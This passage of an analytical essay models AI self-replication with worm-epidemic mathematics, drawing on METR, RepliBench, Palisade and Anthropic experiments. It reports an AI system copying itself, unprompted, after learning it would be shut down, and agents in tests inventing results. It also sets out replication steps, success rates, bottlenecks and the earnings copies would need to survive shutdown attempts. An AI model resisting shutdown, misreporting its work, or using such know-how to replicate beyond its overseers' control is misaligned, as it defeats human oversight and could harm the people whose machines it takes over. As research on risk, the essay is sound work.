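Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai scans from 55.4 million internet addresses, but they estimated that it never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Asghari and colleagues reported 223 million addresses for Conficker in 2009 alone. Press reports of botnets with tens of millions of machines are often based on address counts like these.

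Part of the gap is real turnover. If n hosts are infected at any moment and each infection lasts 1/δ on average, the botnet accumulates about n(1 + δt) infections over a period t. With 250,000 devices and infections that last a week, that comes to nearly eight million in seven months. Turnover also occurs in small outbreaks. In one simulation by Sellke and colleagues, the worm infected about 300 hosts in total, but fewer than 30 were active at any moment.

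Most of the rest probably comes from machines that changed address, as many had in the Code Red counts. If Mirai had 250,000 devices on average, each would have needed only about one new address a day to produce the 55.4 million. Asghari and colleagues plotted the number of different Conficker addresses in February 2011 against the length of the counting period. The total rose in a straight line up to a week, although the daily count was stable. By the sixth day nearly every infected machine had probably already appeared, and the additions were old machines with new addresses. Anyone who looked only at the running total would have thought the botnet was still growing.

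Shared addresses have the opposite effect. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All* compares the number of identifiers with the number of addresses for botnets that gave each member an identifier. The largest had more than 450,000 identifiers but only around 100,000 addresses. Normally a few thousand members were online at once, because machines came and went quickly and the control servers had limited capacity.

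To limit these errors, the Conficker and Mirai studies both counted addresses hour by hour. A machine usually keeps its address for an hour, but an hourly count misses every machine that is switched off. Asghari and colleagues say an earlier model of Conficker's spread, based on the same records, gave skewed results because it ignored address changes, which can cause errors of up to a factor of ten in some countries. Internet providers differ in how often they change addresses, so a comparison between countries may largely reflect the providers' policies.

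The right count depends on its use. The amount of traffic a botnet can send depends on how many infected machines are online at once. A country that wants to know how many people need help cleaning their machines needs to count every distinct infected machine, including those that are off.

### A domain name and a package registry

None of these models includes the mechanism that stopped WannaCry, which began spreading between Windows computers on 12 May 2017. About seven hours later, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an internet domain that he had found in the worm's code. He did not know that each copy tried to contact this domain and stopped if it got an answer. Copies that could not reach the domain kept spreading, but for most of the others β fell to zero at once, while many vulnerable machines were still uninfected. Code Red had likewise stopped at midnight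 because of a date in its program. Extrapolating from the early growth of either worm would have produced a badly wrong forecast, however accurate the data were.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November affected several hundred more. By the definitions used here, Shai-Hulud is partly a virus, because a person or an automatic process has to install an infected package before the program can spread further.

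The worm spread with stolen credentials, so its contact network consisted of the packages each victim could publish and the people who installed them. Its β does not depend on scanning rates or the number of internet addresses. The graph models of the 1990s suit it better than the random constant spread model, and a maintainer of many popular packages is a hub in the sense of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. Counts of infected packages are hard to compare with the counts for Mirai, because one infected package may end up on thousands of machines or on none.

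### What early counts determine

Suppose two worms each start on 10 hosts and at first double every day (r = 0.693 per day). One can infect 100,000 hosts and the other 10 million. Without removal, both follow the logistic curve.

| Day | Infected, pool of 100,000 | Infected, pool of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 319 | 320 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 9,300 | 10,200 |
| 12 | 29,000 | 41,000 |
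| 15 | 77,000 | 317,000 |
| 20 | 99,000 | 5.1 million |
| 25 | nearly 100,000 | 9.7 million |

After eight days the counts differ by only 2.5%, although the final sizes differ by a factor of 100. No statistical method can reliably predict the final size from these counts, because they contain almost no information about it. In the logistic model, the percentage by which the count falls below exponential growth is almost exactly the percentage of the pool that the worm has infected. If the counts are accurate to within 10%, the limit on growth can be detected only when about a tenth of the hosts are infected, and by then the count can double little more than three times. In practice the growth rate r is also uncertain, which delays detection further.

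Mirai, for example, would have grown from 65,000 devices to about 3.7 billion, nearly one for every address on the internet, if it had kept its early doubling time for another 20 hours. It leveled off at less than a ten-thousandth of that number, and nothing in its early growth indicated that it would.

Removal adds another unknown, since early growth depends only on the difference β − δ. The same r of 0.693 per day could come from a worm with no removal, which eventually infects every host. It could also come from a worm with a β of 1.39 and a δ of 0.69, which has an R0 of 2 and levels off at half the pool in the SIS model. The difference matters to defenders because in the second case they could stop the outbreak by doubling the removal rate.

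The date when growth will end is much easier to forecast than the size of the outbreak. The time to infect half the pool is roughly ln(N/I₀)/r, where I₀ is the number infected at the start, so misjudging N by a factor of two shifts this time by only one doubling time. In the table, a pool 100 times as large takes only about a week longer to become half infected.

For worms that scan at random, the vulnerable population can be estimated as N = 2^32 × β/σ, where the scan rate σ is measured separately from the infection data. Dagon and colleagues mention a method by Zou and others that makes this estimate from a worm's initial speed and scan rate. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm with twice the hosts and half the scan rate has the same growth curve, so the estimate of N is only as good as the measurement of σ. Published scan rates for Code Red differed by a factor of two. The formula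 does not apply to Shai-Hulud, for which estimating N would require mapping which accounts can publish which packages.

### Forecasts made in advance

Most of the good fits in this literature were made after the outbreaks, including Staniford's curve for Code Red's first outbreak, the two-factor model and Kesidis's model of Slammer. Asghari and colleagues used a curve with separate parameters for Conficker's growth, peak and decline in each country. That is a sensible way to compare countries, but the curve only describes the peak, and the growth rate would not have predicted it.

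Researchers made few forecasts before the data that could test them were available. Tippett's 1991 forecast was far too high. The IBM group's 1994 and 1995 forecasts got the direction of change right but didn't estimate its size. Staniford was roughly right about when Code Red would stop growing on 1 August 2001, but this was the easier of the two quantities to forecast, and he had already analysed the worm's first outbreak.

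Before Slammer, researchers warned of very fast worms based on calculations of scan rates and network capacity. They had no outbreak of that speed to fit a model to. Slammer confirmed their warnings, but they had not given a date or probability. Moore and colleagues likewise called the arrival of much more aggressive worms inevitable, without saying how many there would be or when.

Dagon and colleagues' test on two later botnets comes closest to checking a model against data not used to fit it. The test used recorded data rather than a prediction published beforehand, covered three weeks, and left out the size of the botnets. None of these forecasts correctly predicted how many machines a new worm would infect.

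## 2023 and 2024: AI copies that pay for their own computers

The worms in these forecasts ran for free on computers they had broken into. An AI replicator could do the same, but it could also rent computers. If it rented them, its spread would depend on whether a copy earns more than it costs to run, a factor that worm models did not need to include.

### Twelve tasks

In 2023 METR, a research organisation formerly called ARC Evals, made this kind of replication something to test for. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

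- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime;
- turn what it has earned into additional computing power;
- set up its weights and software on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted it to cover cases where the weights have already leaked. It therefore also fits open-weight models.

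The researchers built four agents by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to programs that carried out the models' commands and returned the results. Each agent attempted 12 tasks. Some were steps a replicator would need, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-weight model on a rented server, and making sure the agent's own program restarts after a shutdown. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's login details with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and a human overseer was to intercept any messages. If a model refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement, because the study was testing ability rather than willingness.

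The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system. At least one could make a phone call through an online service, list the BBC's most-read articles and look up a figure on Wikipedia. None completed any of the other eight tasks. They repeated failed commands, invented results and misread error messages. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name. In the restart task, another agent issued a command that would have shut down its own program if that program had been running on the same machine.

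Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than real-world replication, so failure was good evidence that these agents could not replicate, although success would not have shown that they could. The researchers also warned that their results could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, or by the same models after further training.

No task required an agent to earn money, and for most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts it needed. The study therefore did not measure how much a copy could earn per hour or how much it would cost to set up another. Later test suites, such as RepliBench, split replication into more steps, each smaller.

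### No decisive barrier

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In this scenario, copies of an AI system operate outside human control, earn money, spend it on computers to run more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR considered how much the copies could earn from crime, how much hardware they could obtain, and whether the authorities could stop them. It found no decisive barrier to their spread.

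This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because barriers can combine. Four obstacles that each halve the number of new copies would reduce a reproduction number of 10 to about 0.6, although no single one would stop the spread. Predicting whether the population will grow therefore requires estimating all the obstacles together.

METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority as a threshold for its evaluations, and there is a good case for doing so. To cause a catastrophe, copies that can support themselves would probably also need other abilities or far more hardware. Legitimate companies would still own most of the world's GPUs and could restrict access to new ones once the problem was known.

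In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still named rogue replication as one of two main precursors of an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire the resources needed to operate independently of humans and to keep them despite attempts at shutdown.

METR judged the danger by the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR extrapolated this to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions that allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally somewhat before the release. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours.

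Even a 20-hour time horizon seemed too short for rogue replication. A replicator would have to work reliably while fraud investigators and police tried to find it, and METR had seen agents do better on software tests than in messy real situations. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR called rogue replication very unlikely within the next six months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise compares GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes with an estimated requirement of weeks.

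By June 2026 the time horizon was a less reassuring measure. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, and more than 270 hours when it counted successful cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still thought that limited capability did more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

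METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. Such agents use their developer's computers, so they do not have to earn money to pay for them.

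In November 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* had separate headings for alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research, but none for replication.

### The margin decides

A simple growth equation helps show what the 2024 argument depends on. METR did not propose this equation, and the numbers used here are invented for illustration. Suppose a copy earns y dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. Setting up a new copy costs k dollars. Copies are lost at rate δ because providers close accounts, people switch off servers or copies make fatal mistakes.

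If the copies spend all their profit on new copies, each one pays for (y − c)/k new copies an hour. This is the equivalent of a worm's infection rate, β. Subtracting losses gives the growth rate, and multiplying by the average lifetime, 1/δ, gives the reproduction number:

r = (y − c)/k − δ, and R = (y − c)/(kδ).

With y = $3, c = $2 and k = $100, a copy pays for a new one every 100 hours on average, which is 0.24 new copies a day. If copies last 30 days on average, R is 0.24 × 30 = 7.2. The growth rate is 0.24 − 0.033 = 0.207 a day, so the population doubles about every 3.4 days.

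If income falls to $2.10 an hour, each copy still makes a profit of ten cents an hour, but R drops to 0.72 and the population dies out. The 30% fall in income reduces R by 90% because running costs take up most of the income. To keep the population stable, each copy must earn its running costs plus kδ, the average hourly cost of replacing lost copies. In this example kδ is 14 cents, so the threshold is $2.14 an hour.

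A copy takes k/(y − c) to earn the cost of a new one. The reproduction number R is the average lifetime of a copy divided by this payback time, so the population grows if the average copy lasts longer than the payback time.

That result assumes that the copies share their money. A hundred copies with a profit of $1 an hour each can then start a new copy every hour. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that finance themselves, also describes an arrangement in which every new copy has its own wallet and keeps all its revenue. A copy then has to save for the full payback time D, and if it is lost before that, its savings may go with it. It survives long enough to start its nth successor with probability e^(−nδD). Adding up these probabilities for all n gives

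R = 1/(e^(δD) − 1).

The table compares the two arrangements, again with c = $2, k = $100 and an average life of 30 days.

| Income per hour | Payback time | R with shared money | Growth with shared money | R if each copy saves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 4.2 days | 7.2 | doubles every 3.4 days | 6.7 |
| $2.50 | 8.3 days | 3.6 | doubles every 8 days | 3.1 |
| $2.20 | 20.8 days | 1.44 | doubles every 47 days | 1.0 |
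| $2.10 | 41.7 days | 0.72 | halves every 74 days | 0.33 |

The arrangement makes little difference to R at $3 an hour, but at $2.20 it determines whether the population grows. The *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) proposal also has agents keep reserves against bad luck, which would delay new copies further.

The unreliability that METR described affects three terms in the equation. If half of all attempts to set up a copy fail after the money is spent, the average cost per working copy doubles to $200, and R falls from 7.2 to 3.6. Mistakes at paid work lower y, and a mistake that locks a copy out of its own server raises δ. Better reliability would therefore raise R through all three terms, and a fairly small advance in the AI model could turn a shrinking population into a rapidly growing one.

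### What a copy would pay

In late 2026, $2 an hour was a plausible cost for a copy that needs only one older-generation GPU. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. The median for the newest generation was $5.45, up from $2.12 two years earlier.

Providers' prices vary widely around the median. On 10 October 2026, IntuitionLabs found the H100 listed at $3.99 an hour from Runpod and Lambda, and at $5.97 from Amazon for capacity booked and paid for in advance. The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests would need two H100s, which together cost about $190 a day at $3.99 an hour each.

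Rental prices also change quickly relative to the margins in the example. Runpod charged $3.29 an hour for an H100 in August, so a copy earning $4.29 an hour on one would have made a profit of $1 an hour then, but only 30 cents in October. With the same k and δ, that lowers R from 7.2 to 2.2. The investor Tunguz reports a larger change for Nvidia's newer B200, whose rental price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026.

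A price rise like this would affect all copies that use the same kind of chip at once. Copies whose income no longer covered the rent would spend their reserves and then shut down, even if nobody was looking for them. In an epidemic model, this is a jump in the removal rate, δ, caused by the market rather than by defenders.

A replicator with enough money could buy hardware instead. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a single H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including the server. If a card costs $30,000, and electricity and space cost 30 cents an hour, a copy earning $3 an hour would need about 15 months to pay for the next card. With an average life of 30 days, R would be only 0.06. Buying is therefore a plausible way to grow only if copies, or at least their hardware, survive for well over a year. People would also have to take delivery of the equipment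 and install it.

### What a copy would earn

There is much less evidence about income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a report by Benavides (2025) of an AI agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, less than the median hourly rent of one older GPU. The $200 is revenue from a single week, and it is not evidence that a second agent publishing another 2,000 posts would earn as much.

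A far worse result appears in the title of a post on samiopenlife, a blog written in the voice of an AI agent: $2,370 spent and $50 earned over 79 days, so income covered about 2% of the costs. Similar hobby projects have mostly lost money too, often because the agents could make things to sell but could not reach customers.

These are self-reports about a few agents, and people are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. They also provide little evidence about crime, which might pay better than blog posts but which nobody can responsibly test on real victims. A server can often run several tasks for a model at once, so income per GPU could be higher than income per task suggests. Still, there is no well-documented public case of an AI agent paying for its own GPU over several months, let alone for a second one.

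Setting up copies may be easier than earning the money for them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing programs designed to rent servers and start more programs like themselves, with no human help after the first. The study ran the unmodified code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market. Such a test can show that the software works and how it responds to prices, but not that customers would pay enough, because their demand was simulated. A file-sharing server also needs far less computing power than one that runs a large language model.

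### Competition, supply and closed accounts

The growth equation keeps y, c, k and δ fixed, so it can only describe a small population. At a doubling time of 3.4 days, one copy would become about 240,000 in two months. Together they would use at least 240,000 GPUs and, at $3 an hour each, take in more than $6 billion a year. Long before then, they would affect the markets where they sold their work and rented their computers.

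The simplest way to include competition is to let each additional copy lower everyone's income by a small amount a. With n copies, income per copy is y₀ − an, where y₀ is what the first copy earns. Then

dn/dt = n × [(y₀ − an − c)/k − δ].

This is the logistic equation again, but a market limits growth instead of a fixed pool of hosts. Growth stops at n = (y₀ − c − kδ)/a. If y₀ is $3 and income per copy falls by one cent for every 100 copies, the population levels off at about 8,600. If the copies also raise the rent by one cent for every 100 copies, the limit falls to about 4,300. As with worms, early growth contains almost no information about this limit.

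The total income available to AI copies also limits their number, and a sum that is large for a criminal gang may pay for only a modest number of GPUs. In the example, a copy needs $2.14 an hour, or about $18,700 a year, to cover its running costs and replacement. A criminal market that paid AI replicators $100 million a year could therefore support about 5,300 copies. If a copy needed two H100s at $3.99 an hour each, the same income would support about 1,400.

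Competition from legitimate companies may matter sooner than competition between copies. If the model is open-weight, any company can run it and sell the same work, with the advantages of an ordinary bank account and a contract for cheaper computing. This would push the price of routine work towards the cost of the computing, leaving almost no profit. The copies would then have to rely on work that legitimate companies refuse to do, or on customers who do not ask whom they are paying.

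AI copies that rent their own computers would compete with AI developers for GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for GPUs in 2026, driven by demand for Anthropic's models and for open-weight ones, with H100 rental prices up 40%. In such a market, a copy may not be able to get another machine quickly even if it has the money. The delay lengthens the generation time, which slows growth even if every copy is profitable.

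Providers and payment companies can also close accounts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* relies on cryptocurrency because an AI agent has no legal identity and would have difficulty using an ordinary bank. Some GPU providers ask for little identification, so the lack of a legal identity is an obstacle but not a complete barrier. Shutting down servers can still work against an AI that replicates reliably, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims otherwise. If each copy earns $3 an hour, the population shrinks when copies survive for less than 4.2 days on average if they share money, or less than six days if each saves alone. At $2.20 an hour with shared money, the limit is nearly 21 days.

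A single large raid limits the population less than a lasting increase in δ. If one provider hosted half the copies and closed all their accounts on the same day, the population would recover in 3.4 days if each copy earned $3 an hour, but in 47 days if each earned $2.20. How much the authorities have to do therefore depends on the margin, for which there is the least evidence.

Copies on hacked machines, by contrast, pay no rent, and they do not need to earn money if they can also find new hosts by hacking. The price of an H100 affects them only through the number of suitable machines other people own. Their growth depends on how often an attempt to copy succeeds, how long it takes, and how soon the owner notices that the GPUs are busy.

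## 2025 and 2026: replication experiments read as measurements

Since 2025 researchers have measured some of these quantities in test networks. Suppose a copy on a hacked machine makes one attempt after another to produce the next. Let F be the average time it needs to find a suitable machine, A the time the attempt itself takes, and p the chance that the attempt leaves a working copy. Then

β = p / (F + A), and R0 = β/δ.

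Code Red needed a fraction of a second per scan, but its p was about one in 12,000. An AI replicator would make far fewer attempts, but a much larger share might succeed. Most of the experiments measured p, and some also timed A, but none measured F or the removal rate, δ, on the open internet.

### Copying to an open machine

Self-copying is easiest when the AI already has access to the target machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested this case with 32 language models, including ones from Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. They connected each model to an agent harness and told it to copy itself, without explaining how. They mainly chose open-weight models because a program that calls a company's model over the internet can't make an independent copy of itself, since the original and the copy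 would both stop if the company switched off its server.

A trial succeeded if the new model and its agent program were running on the second machine and answered requests. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 copied themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Air and colleagues also measured 70% for a model with 32 billion parameters, so size was not the only factor.

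The second machine was a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same physical server. F was therefore practically zero, and p covers only transfer and installation, not hacking. Ten trials also leave wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval is 40% to 89% for seven successes and 2% to 40% for one. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about a third of the time, so some of the other 21 systems could probably copy themselves too.

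Pan and colleagues also found that in some cases a system copied itself to a machine with missing software or too little disk space. In others, a system copied itself without being instructed to, after noticing during another task that people planned to shut it down. These uninstructed cases bear on whether an AI would start replicating on its own, which is an assumption built into the growth equation.

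In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, which divides replication into obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up on new computers, and staying on them for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the tests in a closed environment and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. The five models it tested could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights when security was simple. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

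Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% score means a success rate of less than 7% per attempt. The ten-attempt score is suitable for a replicator that can fail nine times unnoticed, but the per-attempt rate is a better guide if a failed attempt alerts the machine's owner.

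Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 UK AISI report in which the success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, with no spontaneous attempts at replication. The tasks are separate, however, and a replicator that needs four steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, would complete all of them only 13% of the time if failures are independent. UK AISI also acknowledges that, as with METR's 12 tasks, failing is stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than passing is that it can. *RepliBench* covers money and persistence, which the other experiments largely leave out. But its persistence tasks test whether an agent can install itself robustly, not how long it would survive while people were looking for it.

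### Breaking in first

The Palisade tests added hacking. In each run, Air and colleagues gave an agent one container and placed a web application with a single planted weakness in another. The agent had to break in, install a language model with an agent harness, and get the new model to answer requests. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Agent | Model it installed | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
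|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |

The right column depends on how the outbreak starts. Someone who deliberately releases an AI worm can first retrain an open-weight model not to refuse, in which case the rates without refusals apply. If an unmodified model acts on its own, refusals would lower p.

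Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the highest success rate, but it could not copy itself, because its weights are on Anthropic's servers. It installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so the next generation would succeed at Qwen's rate. If Claude and each Qwen copy make ten attempts before somebody removes them, Claude leaves about eight working Qwen copies, and each of these leaves about two more. The reproduction number is therefore about 2 rather than 8, because Claude's higher rate affects only the size of the first generation.

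The targets were easy to break into. They had no firewall or intrusion detection, the prompt named the machine to attack, and each application stored a login for the server it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The harder step was therefore leaving a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but left a working copy in only 30% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 gained full control in 97% of runs and left a working copy in 83% of those. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to agents running out of working memory or transfers taking too long, which better software could reduce without a better model.

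The bottleneck changes if researchers make a different step easier. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, gives rates for a self-replicating agent that had ready-made tools for the copying steps. The agent found about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and installed a copy of itself after 88% of the successful exploits, for an overall rate of about 37%. Exploitation was now the least reliable step and installation the most reliable. Both experiments give a usable p for their own conditions, but combining the highest rate for each step from different studies would describe an agent that nobody has tested.

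Newer models did much better on the Palisade targets. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33%. A rise in p from 6% to 81% multiplies β by 13 if nothing else changes, but raising p from 81% to its maximum of 100% would increase β by at most another 23%. Beyond that, better models would speed up growth on such targets only by finding machines faster, working faster or surviving longer. On well-defended machines, p has much more room to rise because it starts lower.

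### Chains and the length of a generation

A reproduction number above 1 requires copies that can make copies of their own. To test whether copies could do this, Air and colleagues saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, started the new copies, and gave them a different target. The success rate was 19% in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

The targets changed along with the generation, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the apparent decline. The later copies broke in more often, gaining full control in 94% and 96% of runs, but they failed more often at installation. They had the same weights as their parent, but the software around them may have differed, since each agent set up its copy in its own way. The second generation had only ten successes and the third had six, so the last drop could also easily be chance.

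A copy that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to replace itself, which is about three attempts at 33% and 16 at 6%. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy with a 6% success rate has to last about 16 hours, plus the time it spends looking for targets, or the population shrinks.

The best measurement of A comes from a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt, and nobody intervened after that. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed itself there and started the new copy. Three generations took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The chain shows that continuous replication is possible and roughly how long it takes, but one completed chain is too little data to estimate p well. At the 33% success rate of the single-target tests, three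 successes in a row would occur in about 4% of chains.

With p = 1/3, attempts of 54 minutes and targets always available, the number of copies would double about every two hours. If each copy needed a week to find a machine with a suitable GPU and a weakness it could exploit, the doubling time would be about two weeks. The difference, a factor of more than 150, comes entirely from the search time F, which the experiment set to zero by naming the target. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

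### A week among 33 hosts

In June 2026 a Toronto-led team reported on an adaptive worm, in which an AI model works out how to attack each machine instead of relying on one fixed flaw. The team ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in a test network of 33 hosts. The worm reached an average of 20.4 hosts per run, and 44% of its attempts succeeded. Of these experiments, this one came closest to an epidemic, because the worm had several targets at once and had to choose among them.

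Growth from one host to about 20 in seven days gives a rate of

r = ln 20.4 / 7 = 0.43 per day,

and a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.43, or 1.6 days. The estimate is crude because it assumes steady exponential growth for the whole week. By the end the worm had reached 62% of the network, and on a logistic curve new infections would already have slowed a good deal. Fitting that curve to the same two numbers gives a β of 0.56 per day and an early doubling time of 1.2 days. If the worm had instead reached its 20 hosts within two days, and then failed against the rest because they had no weakness it could use, the early doubling time would have been 11 hours. The average total is the same in all three cases.

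Averages over runs can also mislead, because chance has a large effect when each run starts from a single host. If a population grows at a constant rate without limit and averages 20 hosts after a week, about one run in ten will still have only one or two. Growth curves for individual runs would therefore be more useful to a forecaster than a mean final count.

If each attempt was aimed at one new host, a 44% success rate means that about 20 successes required about 45 attempts per run. If growth was steady, the infected hosts in a run add up to about 45 host-days, so each infected host made roughly one attempt a day. In the Palisade chain, a copy finished an attempt in less than an hour. Much of the difference could be time the worm spent exploring the network or waiting for the model to answer, so F + A may be far longer than A even in a network of 33 machines.

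Some hosts had no GPU. The worm could take them over, but they relied on infected machines with a GPU to run the model. These hosts are infections but not copies in the sense used here, so the count of 20.4 overstates the number of independent copies. They share the GPUs' capacity, much as Slammer's victims at one site shared a link, so once the GPUs are busy, another infected host without one adds little to the worm's speed. Defenders may be able to stop several of these hosts by cleaning one GPU machine that they rely on.

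These numbers do not determine R0, because no defender removed infected hosts from this network. The runs stopped because the week was over. At the crude estimate of β, 0.43 per day, defenders would have to remove infected hosts within an average of 2.3 days to stop growth.

Even that threshold is specific to the test network, where the researchers had planted weaknesses. If only a tenth as many machines had a usable weakness and the worm wasted its attempts on the others, β could fall to about 0.04 per day, which would give defenders 23 days. But a larger network might give the worm more targets than the 33 test hosts did, so the threshold could be too high or too low.

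### Television boxes

If suitable GPUs are rare, a replicator might use machines that are plentiful. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They tested the parts of the process in separate experiments, none of which covered all of them.

One experiment tested whether a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. These included small Nvidia boards, Macs, servers and a gaming PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The result is mainly relevant to N, the number of possible hosts. N grew during the 2016 Mirai outbreak when people adapted Mirai to new kinds of device. In Engadget's *What happens when AI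 starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who helped write the 2017 study of Mirai, explains that each new type of chip took human work. He sees the automation of that work as the new element, but he does not think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly.

Copies can also learn from earlier ones. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that notes passed from one generation to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If attempts take equally long, β nearly doubles. Growth would then speed up over the first generations, whereas the Palisade chains seemed to get worse, so a constant p fits neither result.

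For another test, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. The researchers themselves had divided the model among the boxes, which were on one local network and would probably be slower over the internet.

The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with access deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, succeeded on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other, for a total of 39 out of 40. It was far too large for these machines, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on each. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed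 the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, though Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to catch up by the end of 2026.

The experiment infected up to eight machines but produced no new copies as defined here, since nothing suggests that the installed models could have continued the spread. The outbreak would have ended if the server running GLM-5.2 had stopped. Bailey makes a similar objection in Engadget, where he says Anthropic's design is "not full propagation". He expects most devices in a real AI botnet to run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

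### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on television boxes might have a doubling time of days, though nobody observed a population doubling on them. Their estimate agrees with the set-up times that Tom's Hardware reports from the same study. At the speed of the boxes, Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on a new device, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. For Gemma, that is about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second.

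If every set-up succeeded and finding devices took no time, a population of Gemma copies would double every three to six days. It would double every six to 12 days with a success rate of 45% per attempt, and every three to seven days with 84%. The estimate of days is therefore fairly robust to the success rate, p, but less robust to the number of devices each copy needs. If each of the 15 devices took its own 71 hours of work, the next copy would take 44 days. The shorter doubling time requires a copy to solve the problem on one device and then quickly repeat the solution on the others.

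Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of such boxes, had more than two million devices at its peak. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's calculation that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a total capacity of roughly 40 H100 GPUs, or one H100 for every 50,000 devices. Renting that capacity would cost about $160 an hour at the October 2026 price of $3.99 per GPU. Anyone judging such a botnet by its number of infected devices would greatly overestimate its computing power, although 133,000 slow copies in homes around the world would be harder to switch off than 40 rented GPUs.

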